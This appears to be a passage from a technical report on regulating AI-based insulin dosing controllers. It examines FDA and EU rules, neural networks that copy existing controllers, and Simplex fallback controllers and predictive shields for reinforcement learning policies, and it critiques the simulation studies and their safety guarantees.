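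These cases suggest that manufacturers and the FDA are comfortable with advance approval for new hardware connections, where the tests are fairly clear. Advance approval for changes to how the algorithm doses would be a much bigger step, because the manufacturer would have to specify tests that could replace a new FDA review.

### Policies that keep learning

A policy that the manufacturer retrains and tests before each release would fit this system reasonably well. One that changes itself while patients use it is harder to fit in, but the FDA doesn't rule it out. The December 2024 version of its guidance on AI devices covers "continuous learning", meaning automatic changes to the model by software. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should say whether changes will be automatic, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between clinics or patients.

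Existing controllers already change themselves without such a plan. Omnipod 5 recalculates its adaptive basal rate with every new Pod, and the FDA reviewed that process as part of the product. The company would need a new review to significantly change the rule for calculating the rate, but not each time the rule produces a new number. A neural network with fixed weights that used a patient's recent history as an input could probably also adapt without a new review each time, because the software would stay the same.

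If the weights changed for each patient, the manufacturer would need an automatic test for accepting each new version. A month of data from one patient contains 8,640 readings, enough to estimate time in range and perhaps time below 70 mg/dL. But at a rate of 5 severe lows per 100 patient-years, the average patient has one every 20 years, so no test on one patient's data could show that an update had left this risk unchanged.

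The manufacturer could limit how far the policy may change, or keep a fixed safety layer around it. Either way, it would still have to show that its controls work in the "final device design". Because the design never becomes final, the manufacturer would have to show this for every version the policy could become. That is feasible for a ceiling on insulin on board, which engineers can verify independently of the policy, but much harder for a claim that every version will keep glucose in range.

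### The European rules

The European Union puts closed-loop systems in a higher class than the United States now uses for dosing algorithms. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, lists closed-loop systems as an example of Class III, its highest class. Organizations called notified bodies, many of them private companies, assess these devices and issue the certificates. Class III products certified under the previous law can stay on the market until the end of 2027 if their manufacturers met certain conditions, including earlier deadlines for applying under the new regulation.

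Like the FDA, the EU doesn't prescribe a fallback algorithm. Its medical device regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and it requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from any single fault as far as possible. The notified body must approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of a certified Class III device.

A learned policy, such as a trained neural network, would also come under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, but not systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover a simple PID controller. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Its manufacturer must meet requirements for data quality, event logs, human oversight and robustness. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe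 plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but doesn't require them.

As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, manufacturers of dosing algorithms do not yet have to meet them under either timetable.

The AI Act has its own version of a change control plan. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment under the Act. But the Medical Device Regulation still applies, so a manufacturer could still need its notified body's approval for a change in dosing.

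## Learned dosing policies inside a fallback controller or shield

Neural networks have controlled insulin pumps in clinical trials, but mainly as copies of controllers that engineers had written. The evidence on policies that learn to dose by trial and error, and on two safeguards for them, comes mostly from simulation. A fallback controller takes over when the policy proposes an unsafe dose, while a shield checks each proposed dose and blocks or changes the unsafe ones.

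### Networks that copy an existing controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to reproduce the doses of their own model predictive controller, then compared the two in adults with type 1 diabetes. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original controller, according to the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which would make it easier to run on the small processor inside a pump.

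The trial's registry entry, the University of Virginia's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes sheltered conditions. Fifteen adults spent 18 hours on each controller, in random order, under supervision in a hotel, with the same meals and activities both times. All already used Control-IQ, and the trial excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis or passed out from low glucose in the past year. The trial was too small to formally test whether the network was as good as the original. The network controlled insulin delivery for a total of 270 hours, or about 11 days.

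In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), Pryor and colleagues then tested a miniature network at home with six adults, who spent a week on the university's AIDANET system and a week on their usual care. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network used about 1/300 of the memory of the previous version. About 99% of its small automatic boluses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a 0.032-unit difference changes glucose by 1.6 mg/dL. But a system that doses every five minutes would exceed that difference about three times a day, so the size of the largest errors matters more than the size of the typical one.

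The later AIDANET study of 34 people included 12 adolescents, 10 young adults and 12 older adults, according to the conference abstract *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*. The three studies together cover roughly one patient-year with a network in control, far too little to reveal rare harms.

Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomized trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026 and found only seven. The types of system they list include advice for doctors, bolus calculators and AIDANET, but no pump controller that learned by trial and error. In one trial, a machine-learning system recommended doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their time in range over five days was 76.4%, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior specialists chose. Doctors accepted 98.9% of the recommendations, so the trial barely tested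 whether doctors would catch a bad recommendation.

Learned components can also make mistakes that a copied controller would not. The neural network in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, but 16.6% of its detections were false. Each false detection could lead to an insulin dose for a meal the patient had not eaten.

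### Why trial and error is harder to check

When a network is trained to imitate a controller, the correct answer for each training example is the dose the original controller would give. Engineers can compare the two dose by dose before anyone wears the device, and the original controller may already have been through trials. However, small differences in dosing gradually lead to different glucose levels, and the network may then encounter situations that its training examples did not cover.

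A reinforcement learning program learns without being told the correct dose. It tries doses, receives a score called a reward for what happens next, and adjusts its policy to earn a higher total. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) used a reward of up to 10 points per step for glucose close to 140 mg/dL. Under its formula, the penalty is about 31 points at 54 mg/dL but about 16 at 227 mg/dL, which is equally far above the target. The policy learns whichever doses score best, even if a clinician would not choose them.

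This makes errors harder to find because engineers have no reference dose to compare with. The policy also has to try bad doses to learn that they are bad, so most of its training has to happen in a simulator, and it can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Anything the reward leaves out, such as ketones in the formula above, has no influence on training.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a standard way to use a controller that engineers can't fully verify. This advanced controller normally runs the system, while a simpler, verified fallback controller stands by. Before each action, a switching rule checks whether the action would take the system out of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. If it would, the fallback controller takes over.

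Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a small rover that has to avoid obstacles. Its fallback controller first brakes as hard as possible, so the recoverable region depends on the braking distance:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × maximum deceleration)

From its top speed of 0.8 meters per second, the rover needs 0.2 meters to stop at its maximum deceleration of 1.6 meters per second squared. The researchers add 0.2 meters of clearance and 0.01 meters for the sensors' blind spots. The rover is therefore in the recoverable region if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 meters away at top speed, or 0.26 meters away at half speed. Ten times a second, the switching rule simulates the action that the neural network proposes and switches to the fallback if the rover would end up too close to an obstacle.

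The region must contain no unsafe states, and the fallback controller must keep the system inside it once it starts there. If both conditions hold and the switching rule predicts the next state correctly, the system stays safe no matter what the network proposes. The main attraction for a learned policy is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the network itself. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still recommend Simplex as the runtime safety layer for learned controllers in vehicles and robots.

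In the original design, the fallback controller stays in control until someone re-enables the advanced one. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control automatically. Their system also retrains the network while the fallback controller is running, penalizing any action that would take the system out of the recoverable region.

In an experiment with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the training method determined whether networks learned to avoid unrecoverable actions. Some networks trained behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and learned only from the replacements. Others received a penalty for the original action. When tested without any protection from 1,000 starting positions, the networks that had learned only from the replacements proposed an unrecoverable action every time, while those that had received penalties never did. A dosing policy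 trained behind a shield could likewise fail to learn which doses to avoid, which would make it especially dangerous if the shield failed.

### Neural Simplex with simulated insulin

For their insulin study, Phan and colleagues used a patient model that tracked glucose, insulin in the blood and insulin under the skin. The network set the basal rate between meals, and the fallback controller simply stopped the pump.

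The switching rule worked like this:

1. It simulated the network's proposed insulin delivery for one time step.
2. It continued the simulation with the pump off until glucose stopped falling and began to rise.
3. If the lowest value was below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL), the proposed dose was unrecoverable, and the fallback controller took over.
4. It returned control once a simulation showed that the network would not trigger another switch in the next ten time steps.

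Suppose glucose is 130 mg/dL and the model predicts a low point of 85 if the pump stops now. If the network's next dose would bring the low point down to 65, the switching rule rejects the dose. The rule in effect caps insulin on board at a level that depends on current glucose.

The researchers deliberately stopped the network's training early so that it would make mistakes. They then ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting states. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the rest, so retraining seems to have worked quickly. (The paper puts the number of updates at 61, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, since the network should update at least once in each.)

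Next, they tested the network without the fallback controller from 1,000 starting states. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterward. Its total reward nearly tripled, mainly because the runs lasted all 500 steps instead of ending after an average of 217. The average reward per step rose only from about 3.8 to 4.8, out of a possible 10.

The 1,000-to-0 result is evidence that retraining improved a deliberately bad network. Those runs didn't use the fallback controller, so they don't measure how well it protects a patient. That protection follows from the mathematics if the assumptions hold.

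### The assumptions in a real patient

Unlike the rover, which can stay parked forever, a person with type 1 diabetes can't stay on the fallback controller for long, because it stops the insulin pump. Phan and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only low glucose as unsafe. If they had also counted ketoacidosis, no state would have been recoverable under their fallback controller, because a patient who never receives insulin again eventually develops it. The switching rule also counts stopping the pump as safe, so a faulty network that gave no insulin would never trigger it.

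A usable fallback controller would have to restart insulin, perhaps at a reduced basal rate. Engineers would have to find the states from which that rate leads to neither dangerously low nor dangerously high glucose. The switching rule would also have to account for how long the pump had already been off.

The patient model is linear, so doubling a dose doubles its effect, and it doesn't include meals. Leaving out meals is cautious with respect to low glucose, because food would raise the predicted low point. But it also means the network never learns to dose for a meal, which is when the largest doses are needed. The model also leaves out exercise, which can make each unit of insulin lower glucose further. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL and 2 units of insulin have yet to act. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, glucose should fall to 80 mg/dL, so the state counts as recoverable. If a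 long walk has raised the effect to 70 mg/dL per unit, glucose falls to 40 mg/dL even if the fallback controller stops the pump immediately.

Phan and colleagues note that a network may perform badly if the patient differs from the one it was trained on. But the same mismatch would also affect the switching rule, which uses the patient model to determine what is recoverable. It could also affect retraining, because the system simulates the consequences of rejected doses instead of trying them. The network would learn to avoid doses that are dangerous in the model, which may not be the ones dangerous for the patient.

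The controllers also received the exact values of all three quantities. A real device has only a delayed sensor reading and a record of the insulin it ordered. If the user has taken an extra injection, or if the sensor reads 110 mg/dL when glucose is 80, the switching rule will classify an unrecoverable state as recoverable. The researchers acknowledge that reconstructing the full state from past data is prone to error.

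Checking only the next step is safe if the recoverable region is correct, but uncertainty about the patient makes the region's boundary hard to determine. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor that looks further ahead. It calculates a set containing every state the system could reach within a given time, then checks a mathematical safety certificate across the whole set. If the check fails, the monitor can trigger a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region.

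Henzinger and colleagues suggested the time needed to stop a vehicle as a possible horizon, and tested the monitor on a simulated satellite rendezvous. For insulin, the equivalent would be the several hours a dose takes to wear off. Over a horizon that long, the widening that can make set-based proofs fail could make almost every dose fail the check.

### Eight safe-learning algorithms and unfamiliar patients

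Phan and colleagues started with a deliberately weak network. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained policies fully and then gave them new patients. They tested eight algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which adds a limit on harm to the usual goal:

maximize the expected reward, while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit

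The cost here is a score for dangerous glucose levels. The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out occasional disasters. With a limit of 100, a policy that scored 50 on 99 days and 5,000 on the hundredth would pass, with an average of 99.5.

The simulator is based on the UVA/Padova equations and covers children, adolescents and adults. It models type 1 diabetes, and type 2 diabetes with or without a pump. Every five minutes, a policy can recommend a bolus, a meal, both or neither, but basal insulin stays fixed. The policy also receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal in advance, so the simulator doesn't test fully automatic dosing.

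Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each age group and type of treatment, each on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, or about 48 simulated years. They then tested each policy for seven simulated days on nine other patients, and repeated the whole process with three random seeds. The table shows average time in range without a shield and, for type 1 diabetes, how much it changed when they added their predictive shield.

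| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change with shield, type 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 points |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 |

Seven of the eight lost 8 to 13 points on unseen patients. PCPO was the exception only because it had failed to learn. During training, the other seven had met the researchers' standard of more than 80% time in range, but none met it with new patients. Averaging the paper's separate results for the three types of treatment gives a smaller loss, about 5 to 12 points, but the same pattern.

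The loss probably depends heavily on training with a single patient. Kwon and colleagues did this to represent a setting where patient data are scarce, but a manufacturer would presumably train on hundreds of virtual patients and perhaps on real data too. The benchmark is therefore evidence that a limit satisfied in training may not hold elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence of how large the loss would be in a commercial product.

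The runs without a shield still had some protection, because the simulator blocks any bolus when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, requires an interval between boluses and allows no more than eight a day. A policy without those limits might have done worse.

### How the predictive shield works

The shield uses a neural network to forecast glucose after each possible action. This predictor has learned several typical patterns of glucose change. For each patient, it finds the weighted mix of patterns that best fits recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient without further training.

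The shield's response depends on the current glucose level:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favors a snack of about 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalizes every bolus.
2. From 60 to just under 80, it makes no predictive check.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the boluses that the policy rates most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts the result. It penalizes any pair that would take glucose below 80 or above an upper limit, which it sets somewhat below 180.
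4. If no check finds a problem, it leaves the policy's choice unchanged.

A separate rule discourages all but the smallest boluses when glucose is between 70 and 180.

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 percentage points in time in range for type 1 diabetes, but this matches the table only if CUP and PCPO are left out. The average across all eight algorithms is 4.5 points. Gains were larger in type 2 diabetes with a pump, up to 14 points for PPO-Lag. Without a pump, time in range improved for all eight algorithms, but glucose became more variable for three of them.

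The shield gets its options from the policy, so it did little for PCPO. It also needs the patient to cooperate, because it sometimes recommends eating. Across all treatments, the average gain fell from 4.9 points when virtual patients followed every recommendation to 3.2 when they followed half. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried four penalty sizes in each case and reported the one with the best time in range.

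For seven of the algorithms, the shield was active in 28–34% of decisions, or at least 80 times a day, so it does a good part of the dosing. It is also more complex than the policies it supervises. Each policy has two hidden layers of 64 units, with about 5,000 weights before the output layer, whereas the shield's learned predictor has 389,500. Simplex instead uses a simple, verified component to supervise a complex one. With this shield, engineers would have to establish that the larger model is reliable.

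### The theorem and the 10 mg/dL margin

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee about low glucose. Suppose that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits an action only when every forecast value is at least 70 + ε, then:

probability that glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL ≥ 1 − α

The proof takes one step. With ε set at 10, the lowest forecast for a permitted action is at least 80. If the forecast is no more than 10 too high, true glucose is at least 70. The theorem is correct, but safety then depends entirely on α, the chance that the predictor makes a larger error. The guarantee also covers only one forecast period at a time. Even with α at 1%, a device that relied on it for a dozen separate two-hour periods a day could fail about once every eight days.

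The researchers set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main test. But on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error exceeded the margin in all three age groups: 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children.

Only overestimates matter for this guarantee, so the average error doesn't give α directly. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a single forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 27% of the time for adults and 40% for children. The theorem requires every forecast in the period to stay within the margin, so α would be at least that large. Errors may be smaller when glucose is near 80, where they matter most, but the researchers would have to measure errors in that range separately.

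Real sensors would make the problem harder. The simulated readings already include noise and some drift, but in everyday use the sensor's error alone can be as large as the margin. Thabit and Hovorka reported an error of 9–11% for sensors in 2016, which is 8–10 mg/dL at a glucose level of 90 mg/dL. Lag in the readings can add another 30 mg/dL during exercise. The predictor also learned from simulated patients, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts.

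A wider margin would help only up to a point. With a margin of 30 mg/dL for children, the shield would penalize any action with a forecast below 100 or above 150 mg/dL. After an ordinary meal, hardly any dose could keep glucose in that range, so the shield would penalize nearly every action. More accurate forecasts would work better, as would a margin that widens only when the forecast is uncertain.

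### The pause between 60 and 80 mg/dL

Kwon and colleagues turn off the predictive check in this range and rely on the policy instead, because small amounts of noise made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending snacks. This avoids the overreaction, but it removes the forecast when a patient is closest to harm, and the theorem doesn't cover decisions the shield hasn't checked.

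Suppose glucose is 78 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. Because the shield makes no forecast, a small bolus is still possible until the sensor reads below 70. Nine minutes later, glucose reaches 60. At that rate it reaches 54 in another three minutes, less than the five minutes between decisions and too soon for a snack to work. A predictive suspend rule such as Tandem's Basal-IQ would already have stopped basal insulin.

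The shield could keep using the forecast without recommending repeated snacks. It could block all boluses when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL and recommend food only once in a set period. Wrongly blocking a bolus in this range would rarely do much harm.

### Penalties that leave unsafe doses possible

The shield usually makes an unsafe dose less likely instead of forbidding it. A policy assigns each action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the score of an unsafe action, a penalty the researchers choose in advance for each algorithm. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of an action by about 150, and subtracting 10 by about 22,000.

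This works well if the policy is undecided. The table shows what happens to an unsafe dose when the only alternative is safe.

| Probability before the shield | After a penalty of 5 | After a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% |

If the policy is almost certain to choose a wrong dose, the smallest penalty hardly changes the outcome. Neural networks can be very confident in unfamiliar situations, which the shield is meant to handle. Even a 4% chance is high for a system that makes 288 decisions a day, though few of those decisions would involve such a dose.

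The theorem covers only actions that the shield permits, so it doesn't apply when the policy takes a penalized one. Another gap appears when none of the actions the shield checks pass. The shield penalizes them all equally, so their relative odds stay the same, and probability shifts toward boluses that the policy rated less likely and the shield never checked.

One advantage of soft penalties is that a wrong forecast can't rule out a dose the patient needs. But a fixed safety layer would normally apply a hard limit after the policy has chosen, as a ceiling on insulin on board does. To make the predictive check a hard limit, engineers would have to specify what the pump does when every option fails the check, which would require a real fallback controller.

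### The rule-based shield is a poor stand-in for a suspend rule

Kwon and colleagues compared their predictive shield with a rule-based one, which they say mimics the low-glucose suspend feature of commercial pumps. The table shows its effects on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, averaged over the seven algorithms that trained successfully.

| | No shield | Rule-based shield | Predictive shield |
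|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.8% | 75.7% | 84.1% |
| Low-glucose events | 11.9% | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| High-glucose events | 2.6% | 12.0% | 1.9% |

The event rates and time in range don't add up to 100%, so the event rates are useful mainly for comparing the shields. The rule-based shield prevented far more lows than the predictive one but led to many more highs. Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules handle new patients badly, and their overall risk score, which counts both highs and lows, did rise for all eight algorithms. But the result is less clearly a failure for a layer meant mainly to prevent severe hypoglycemia.

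The rule-based shield also does things that no commercial suspend rule does:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it makes the patient eat and blocks boluses.
- Above 250, it forces a correction bolus if less than 2 units of bolus insulin are on board.
- Below 100 and falling, it blocks boluses.

It never stops basal insulin, as a suspend rule would. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which forced corrections can cause lows, which lead to forced meals and new highs. The limit of 2 units is also the same for every patient, although the virtual patients weigh between 24 and 111 kilograms. Two units might be modest for a large adult but dangerous for a small child.

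The comparison is therefore good evidence against using fixed thresholds to force insulin and food, but it provides little evidence about the suspend rules that did well in ASPIRE In-Home and PROLOG. A fairer test would let the rule-based shield stop and restart basal insulin, prevent it from triggering corrections, and set its insulin limit for each patient.
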